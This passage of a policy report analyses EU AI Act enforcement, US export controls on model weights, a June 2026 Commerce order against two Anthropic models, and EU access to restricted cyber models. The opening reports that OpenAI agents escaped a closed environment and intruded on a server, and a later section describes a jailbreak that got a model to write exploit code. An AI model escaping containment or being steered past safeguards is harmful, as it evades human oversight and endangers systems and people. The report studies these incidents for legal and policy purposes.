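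Regnier's claim needs more support, and the best available is the last sentence of Article 2(8): "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment" to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as letting a system handle real customers for a month. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by accident, when they escaped the closed environment in which the company had meant to keep them.

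Even if the exclusion no longer applied, the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market, and breaking into a server does not supply a product to anyone. Pistillo sets out several arguments for applying the Act to models that companies use internally, but still thinks that testing before internal use arguably falls outside it. His arguments would help the Commission only if OpenAI was already using the research model for other work, and even then the Commission would have to deal with an exception for models that exist solely for scientific research.

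For this model, the lawyers who favour the exemption have the better case on the Act's wording. But the Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the model behind it is on sale. A court might give weight to that argument, but it would also need evidence of an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, which may be why the AI Office asked in November which incidents had affected Europe.

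The AI Office can avoid much of this dispute by asking how OpenAI contains and monitors the other models it sells in Europe. If the second model involved in the intrusion was already on the European market, OpenAI's duties for that model applied regardless of the dispute. The dispute would matter far more if the AI Office demanded access to the research model itself under Article 92, because it would then need legal authority over that model.

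### What had not happened by late November

As of 24 November 2026, the date of Uuk's newsletter, there was no public sign that the AI Office had compelled an evaluation under Article 92 or fined anyone under the AI Act. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet gone that far. There was also no public sign that a company had refused to answer on national security grounds, although a company could have left something out of its reply without the public knowing.

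Campaigners wanted quick action. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI as saying, before enforcement began, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". An unnamed EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The lack of an evaluation may therefore reflect political caution as well as the time needed to read the replies.

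The replies reveal little about how a company would respond to a demand for deeper access. A company can describe its test environments in general terms without giving a foreign official a login, source code or a model with its safeguards off. Its lawyers can also leave out technical details that might need an export licence. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer every question in full and still refuse a later evaluation because American law forbids it.

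The requests could still reveal a conflict. If a company withholds a test report and cites American or Chinese law, the AI Office learns which law the company relies on and what it covers. If the company leaves unexplained gaps, the Office can argue that the information is insufficient and proceed to an evaluation. The answers on external evaluation may be the most useful, because they could show that a company has already given outside testers the kind of access it later refuses the AI Office.

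## United States export controls on model weights, from the 2025 diffusion rule to its repeal

The American export control list had an entry naming model weights for 22 months, until 19 November 2026. The entry came from a rule that the Biden administration issued in its final days and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. The rule still matters because it shows which foreign bodies the US government was willing to trust with a frontier model, and on what conditions.

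### How the Export Administration Regulations work

A company that wants to export an item subject to the EAR first classifies it. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. In 4E091, the code BIS created for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the regulations but match no entry are classified as EAR99 and rarely need a licence.

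Next the company checks the destination. Each entry lists the reasons for the control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, and each reason applies to a particular set of countries, so the same item may need a licence for Iran but not for Belgium. The company must also find out who will receive the item and how they will use it, because Part 744 of the regulations requires a licence for certain users and uses even when the classification alone does not.

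If the export needs a licence, the company checks whether a licence exception applies. *License Exceptions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. If no exception fits, the company applies to BIS, which judges some applications case by case and others under a presumption of approval or denial.

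### What the diffusion rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Much of the rule limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also created classification 4E091 for the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, which it defined as any values learned during training. Fine-tuning counted towards the total number of operations, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

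That threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have counted as posing systemic risk under European law, but 4E091 would not have required a licence to export its weights from the United States.

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Outsiders can often look up or reverse-engineer a model's architecture, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, and acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies were already storing weaker models worldwide.

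The rule did not control published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Developers could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private, as long as the extra training stayed under 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure was the amount of training needed to match the best open model. The percentage would have taken over once that figure passed 8 × 10^25 operations, since

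0.25 × 8 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^25.

Closed models that were no better than the best open model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen with each stronger open release. If the rule had still been in force when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, some older American models might have become exempt.

The rule also covered weights made abroad. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to a foreign product because American technology or equipment helped to make it. BIS applied this to any closed model above the threshold that a developer had trained outside the United States on advanced chips subject to the regulations. A French developer that trained such a model in a French data centre would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to Poland. It would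 also have needed one to give them to a French authority, because the rule covered transfers within a country.

BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on APIs and user applications, which it saw as the way for people abroad to benefit from models whose weights they could not hold. The AI Office could therefore have tested an American model over a network without triggering 4E091. The control also did not cover the source code of a model's filters, because source code is not learned through training.

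### A request from Brussels under the 2025 rule

If BIS had enforced the rule, 4E091 would have covered the weights of a closed American model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and that no open model could match. If the AI Office had demanded a copy of those weights, the company would have needed a licence to send them to Belgium, as it would for any other destination.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed only one license exception for 4E091, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025) lists the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the 27 EU member states (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden).

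eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the conditions for weights. The recipient had to be an "entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company's headquarters, in a listed country. It could be located anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under American arms embargoes and include China. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* summarises these as baseline security for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and standards for personnel.

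A public authority probably counted as an "entity" under AIA. The phrase "ultimate parent company" suggests that BIS had businesses in mind, but BIS did not exclude public bodies from AIA as it did from the diffusion rule's exception for chip manufacturing. It limited that exception to "private sector end users", a term it defined to exclude firms under the control of foreign governments. The AI Office could therefore probably have used AIA, since the European Commission has its headquarters in Brussels.

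The absence of 17 EU member states from the list would not have stopped the AI Office from receiving model weights, because the exception depended on where the recipient had its headquarters, not on its membership. It would have been a problem for organisations the office works with, such as ENISA, which has its headquarters in Athens, because Greece was not on the list. An outside evaluator from Vienna or Warsaw could not have received the weights under AIA either, and BIS would have presumptively denied it a licence.

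Sharing model weights with the AI Office's Polish or Greek staff would mostly not have required a licence, because the rule waived the requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in listed countries. Officials on short secondments from national governments, and members of the scientific panel, might not have qualified.

Storage would probably have been the hardest condition to meet, because the AI Office would have needed a secure facility before the weights arrived. If it had none, the company could still have applied for a licence. BIS said it would presume in favour of approving applications for the listed countries, but an application would have let the US government attach its own conditions to a European investigation.

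### The repeal, in two steps

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

The rule remained on the books, although many accounts treated this as its end. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that BIS still planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement. BIS took 18 months to do so. The eCFR still included exception AIA on 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

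From then until 19 November, a company that received a demand for its weights would have faced a licence requirement that was still law but that the government had promised not to enforce. A careful company would probably have asked BIS for written confirmation before relying on that promise, since breaking export law can be a crime.

The promise also had limits that BIS later had to clarify. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance on advanced chips in which BIS said that licences were still required for companies headquartered in China, other D:5 countries or Macau, wherever those companies operated. That requirement predated the diffusion rule, so the promise did not cover it.

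BIS formally repealed the controls on weights in its interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it released on 15 November 2026 and which took effect on publication four days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule removed 4E091, exception AIA and the foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS kept some other parts of the diffusion rule, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The interim final rule is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

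The official reason in May 2025 was that the diffusion rule's requirements were "burdensome", as Kharon reported. Morrison Foerster adds that industry and American allies had protested. The press release for the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the new controls as a way to stop companies getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. It doesn't mention the repeal or model weights. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

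The complaint that the rule was burdensome is much stronger for chips than for weights. The chip provisions would have imposed quotas, certificates and reports on a worldwide trade, while the weights provisions applied to a handful of closed models whose developers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), already kept the weights private. BIS had estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions, with an ordinary application taking about half an hour. That estimate covers paperwork but not lost sales or delays, which would also have fallen mostly on the chip trade.

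The main argument for keeping 4E091 is the one BIS gave in 2025, that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a frontier model. But a licence requirement does not stop a thief from breaking into a server in California, and companies already have strong commercial reasons not to send their weights abroad. The control would have been most useful when a company wanted to store weights overseas, because it tied the licence exception to security standards. The repeal removed those standards along with the licence requirement.

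Lawyers have criticised the November rule more for the powers it adds than for those it removes. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past data-centre deals "contestable", and WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for everything in the rule.

### How the November rule reaches a service

WilmerHale is doubtful because BIS used to treat renting out computing power as a service outside its rules. Under the new § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

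The licence requirement applies to the chips, but the service provided with them triggers it. If a data centre in Norway already owns the chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", although no chip has moved. The owner then needs a US licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. The bill has not become law, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had that power.

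The rule does not directly restrict the AI Office, because it concerns chips and customers linked to D:5 countries or Macau. But a company that gives a European official a login to a model can no longer rely as comfortably on BIS's old view of cloud services. The analogy between renting a computer and querying a model can now be used to argue for controlling queries as well as against it, although BIS would still have to identify something that the company exports when it answers a query from a server in California.

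### The same request after 19 November 2026

If the AI Office now asks the same company for the same weights, the first step has a different result because the list no longer has an entry specifically for weights. Unpublished weights made in the United States are probably still subject to the regulations as technology or software, but if no other entry fits, they are EAR99 and can normally go to Belgium without a licence. The AI Office would use the weights to check compliance with product rules, which does not resemble the weapons and military uses that Part 744 mainly targets.

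Under the published rules alone, the company could probably send the weights to Brussels without asking the Commerce Department. It could still argue that the AI Act does not entitle the AI Office to a copy. But if it cites American export law as its reason for refusing, it should be able to name the specific control or letter that prevents the transfer.

The other entries on the control list are the least likely obstacle to exporting the weights. Some cover technology for making dangerous pathogens, and others cover software for delivering cyberattacks. BIS could claim that a model with strong hacking abilities falls under the software entries, but these are written for purpose-built tools and fit a general-purpose model poorly. The files that come with the weights are more likely to be controlled. For example, a biological test report that includes working laboratory instructions could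 contain controlled technology even if the model itself needs no licence.

End-use controls could apply if the company knew that someone in Brussels meant to pass the weights to a weapons programme or a foreign army. BIS could more plausibly worry about theft, because a second copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If Chinese intelligence stole that copy from a Commission server, China would have the weights just as if the company had exported them there.

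BIS can act on such a concern by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Several sections of Part 744 allow these letters when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a prohibited use or user. The department can restrict a particular company's models this way without first publishing a rule, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. The November rule added another such power, but the National Law Review (2026) describes it as covering items at risk of diversion to the restricted data-centre use. It is therefore aimed at chips and would be an awkward basis for stopping a transfer of weights to a regulator.

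BIS could also put weights back on the control list without the public consultation that is usually required, because the statute that authorises the regulations exempts such rules. The diffusion rule took effect two days before it was published. A company that agreed in December to send its weights in March could need a licence by then.

### The exception for cooperating governments

American law has a separate exception for foreign governments, known as GOV. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (text as of June 2026) allows exports to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use on any cooperating government's territory. Cooperating governments are the national governments of the countries in Country Group A:1, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan.

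BIS had said that AIA was the only licence exception available for model weights controlled under 4E091, so the GOV exception could not have helped the AI Office under the diffusion rule. GOV could become useful if a new BIS rule or another list entry required a licence for weights in future.

The AI Office almost certainly does not qualify. It is not an agency of a national government. An intergovernmental organisation can count as a cooperating government only if all its members do, and the regulation gives the European Aviation Safety Agency, an EU body, as an example that fails this test. The comparison is not exact, because the aviation agency has some non-EU members. But a single EU member state outside Group A:1 is enough to exclude the Commission, and Cyprus is probably outside it, because the group largely follows the membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms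 and dual-use exports to which Cyprus does not belong.

A national agency in Berlin or London would have a much better case. The table compares how the two exceptions apply to some bodies that might want a copy of the weights. The answers for AIA assume the recipient met the storage conditions.

| Recipient | AIA, removed in November 2026 | GOV, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, Brussels | Probably | No |
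| ENISA, Athens | No | No |
| German government agency | Probably | Yes |
| Polish government agency | No | Probably |
| UK AISI | Probably | Yes |
| Private evaluator with headquarters in Paris | Yes | No |

Germany's eligibility would not help the AI Office much, because a German agency that received weights under GOV for its own official use could not simply forward them to the Commission.

GOV also excludes certain encryption and cybersecurity items, so it would not cover a model that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified as a hacking tool. It would not normally override an is-informed letter either. According to BIS, licence exceptions lift the requirements of General Prohibitions One, Two, Three and Eight, while the end-use restrictions of Part 744 come under General Prohibition Five. A company with such a letter would need a licence even to send its weights to the British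 government.

BIS could write an exception for the AI Office. The regulations in the eCFR already include one for Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, which may receive equipment and software for its inspections even though its members include Cyprus. Another lets inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention see controlled technology at an American site and discuss it with the staff, provided they keep business information strictly confidential. An AI Office inspector would need similar access, but the United States accepted chemical weapons inspections by treaty and has made no such agreement about the AI Act.

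## The June 2026 order that treated access to a model as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, although ordinary users never received either model's weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. If its legal reasoning was right, giving the AI Office a login to an American model can be an export, and the department can require a licence for it.

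### From a voluntary preview to a shutdown

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had issued a much softer executive order. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show frontier models to the government before release. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give officials access up to 30 days early and agree with them on "trusted partners" who would get a model first. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had 60 days to decide which models the framework would cover, so it was not yet running when Anthropic launched its next models.

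Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

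Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off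 both models for everyone, including Americans.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Two weeks later, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 organisations, all of them American. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

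On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

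Foreign partners did not immediately gain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for more Glasswing members, domestic and international. The report that ENISA had gained access came only in September.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the detailed public account of the government's case given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. There was also concern about who had Mythos 5, as Semafor reported that the United States thought some of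 Anthropic's partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to recall models over such findings. The company later tested other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided it came from a transparent process set out in statute.

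Under Secretary Kessler of BIS defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global reports that he would not confirm or deny a story that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

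These accounts are hard to reconcile without the government's evaluation. Anthropic has the better evidence on the specific jailbreak, although it comes mostly from the company's own tests. The government had a stronger argument available, based on what the model could do without its filters. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, that Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, and that someone will probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. But restricting access by nationality is a poor remedy for that risk, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well.

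### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. The section allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.

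The other, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. An example would be software that a Chinese military intelligence service could use to break into foreign networks.

The second ground fits the threat better than the order, because the provision concerns a short list of countries and the letter covered every foreign national in the world. The provision does cover diversion, so Commerce could argue that someone in Beijing can use an account opened in Brussels. Even so, Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters have typically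 covered sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

The first ground has a procedural problem. Four members of the House asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to sign off on is-informed letters. That is a reasonable defence of the letter under § 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain why the Commerce Department could skip the separate process for emerging technologies.

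### Whether using a model exports it

Both grounds depend on the assumptions that export law controls the model and that letting a person use it is an export. Lawyers called both assumptions novel.

Mayer Brown says this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In export law, "technology" means information, such as the drawings for a turbine, that is required to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter does not identify that other item. The control list still had its unenforced entry for model weights in June 2026, but Mayer Brown does not list that entry among the grounds.

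The second assumption contradicted the bureau's own advice. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department also has to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

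The essay also considers that the department might reply that access could amount to a slow transfer of the model, because a rival can ask it a massive number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. This answer is good for a foreigner in California but weaker for an official in Brussels, because sending a program abroad can be an export even if it is only object code. The better argument for the official is that the company has not sent her a program at all.

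Another difficulty for the department's theory is that the EAR does not cover published software, an exemption the essay suggests Anthropic could have used. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had already released it to the public, since almost anyone could sign up. The department could reply that Anthropic's terms of use restricted what customers did with the model. In any case, the exemption argument would not work for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

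Rozenshtein offers a theory that would serve the Commerce Department better. Some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build or use a listed hacking tool, and those answers do cross the border. But most answers contain no such information, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous ones. The dispute over the jailbreak would then matter legally as well as politically. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers.

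Under the June rules, the critics had the stronger argument about whether ordinary use of a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government than most critics and calls its legal framework plausible, also finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give the department this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American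 AI* (2026) reports.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures also pass bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. BIS's own statements and actions over nearly twenty years are stronger evidence.

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* could cover more than rented chips. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item under U.S. jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. An official at the AI Office who queries a model from Brussels would fit the definition if the model counts as an item and the secretary makes that determination.

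The bill would settle whether BIS can regulate remote access, but not whether a model counts as an item, and it would not by itself require a licence for any model. It was still pending in early December 2026, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. BIS had already acted without the pending bill in November, when it made some chip licences depend on a data centre's remote customers.

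### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, who counted as foreign nationals under the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement.

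Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers were from Spencer Fane, whose commentary on the withdrawal is very critical of the government. In the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of these lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

No court is known to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and a ruling may not come soon. A customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once access is restored, and a judge may well decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. A developer has more at stake, but it needs the department's goodwill for its next release.

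### The EU's response

The European Commission responded within two days, saying it was assessing the practical consequences for European users and that measures against the risks of advanced models "should not be discriminatory against partners". On Monday 15 June, Commissioner Virkkunen wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. She also used the episode to press for quick adoption of a package of measures to reduce the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology.

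The Commission's complaint about discrimination fits the exemption of 26 June much better than the letter of 12 June. The letter treated a Belgian no worse than a Chinese citizen, and the shutdown that followed affected Americans too. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary published by IAPP, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The exemption, however, restored Mythos 5 to American institutions while allied governments were still waiting. Whatever the motive, government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

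These public statements were about European users and technological dependence. They did not cover what the order could mean for the AI Office, whose power to demand access to models was due to begin seven weeks later.

### Could an EU evaluation need an American licence?

Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the AI Office test Fable 5 that month, even through an ordinary customer's login with all safeguards on. The exemption of 26 June would not have helped, because it allowed a German engineer at one of the listed American companies to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but not a German official at the AI Office.

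Hiring an American to run the tests might not have avoided the problem either. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the order could also affect foreign nationals who used the models indirectly, through software that passed their requests along. If the AI Office had written the questions and a contractor in Washington had sent back the answers, that would have closely resembled indirect use. Anthropic could more safely have run its own tests and sent a summary of the results, though the AI Office would then have had to trust the company's work.

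How much of this would apply to a future order depends on what the department treats as the export. If only the weights count, the AI Office can still do all its testing through an API. If dangerous answers count, it can test the ordinary product fairly freely, but a test of hacking ability with the safeguards off might need a licence, because the test is meant to produce such answers. Every login needs a licence only if access itself counts, as in the June letter, and that theory has the weakest legal support.

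As of early December 2026, the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer applies, so the June order gives Anthropic no reason to refuse the AI Office access to either model. No other developer is publicly known to have received such a letter.

The legal theory is weak, but another letter could still stop an evaluation. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but switched off its models the same evening rather than risk prosecution. Most companies would do the same and argue later, and the AI Office would lose access in the meantime. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker stays out of the voluntary process.

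## How EU bodies negotiated access to restricted American models in 2026

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the EU was already negotiating for access to it. Anthropic had previewed the first version of Mythos in April and given it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, nearly all of them American. The Commission was also talking to OpenAI about GPT-5.5-Cyber, another restricted model for finding flaws in software. OpenAI offered access within days of announcing the model, while Anthropic took about eight weeks to make an offer. The Commission could not confirm until September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

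### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May and limited it to vetted security teams. By 11 May it had offered the model to the Commission in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who handles its relations with governments. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Osborne said OpenAI was also contacting member states.

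Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and welcomed its "intent" to provide it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber accessibile alla Commissione UE* overstated this by reporting that the Commission had asked for access and obtained it. The Commission had not yet decided who would use the model, but Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, as candidates. OpenAI also listed the AI Office among the bodies that could use the model, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) va oferi UE acces la noul model GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

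Neither OpenAI nor the Commission is known to have said which EU body eventually received GPT-5.5-Cyber or how that body used it. Regnier said only that access would help the Commission follow the model's deployment and address security concerns. Punto Informatico guessed that officials would look for flaws in the Commission's own software, because in February intruders had broken into the system that manages its mobile devices. ENISA received a later model, GPT-6 Astra, about a week after its launch and was testing it in September, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

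Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* suggests that OpenAI wanted better relations with Brussels, which was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine under EU law. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. OpenAI's offer could give the EU much of what it wanted from Anthropic, since UK AISI had found that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of its expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos 68.6 per cent.

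### Whether ENISA had Mythos in June

The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by 11 May, but Regnier said they were not yet at a stage where he could speculate about access. It is unclear whether the Commission had asked for it. Punto Informatico reports that Regnier confirmed a request, while The Decoder reports that he dodged a journalist's question about whether there had been one. A few days earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

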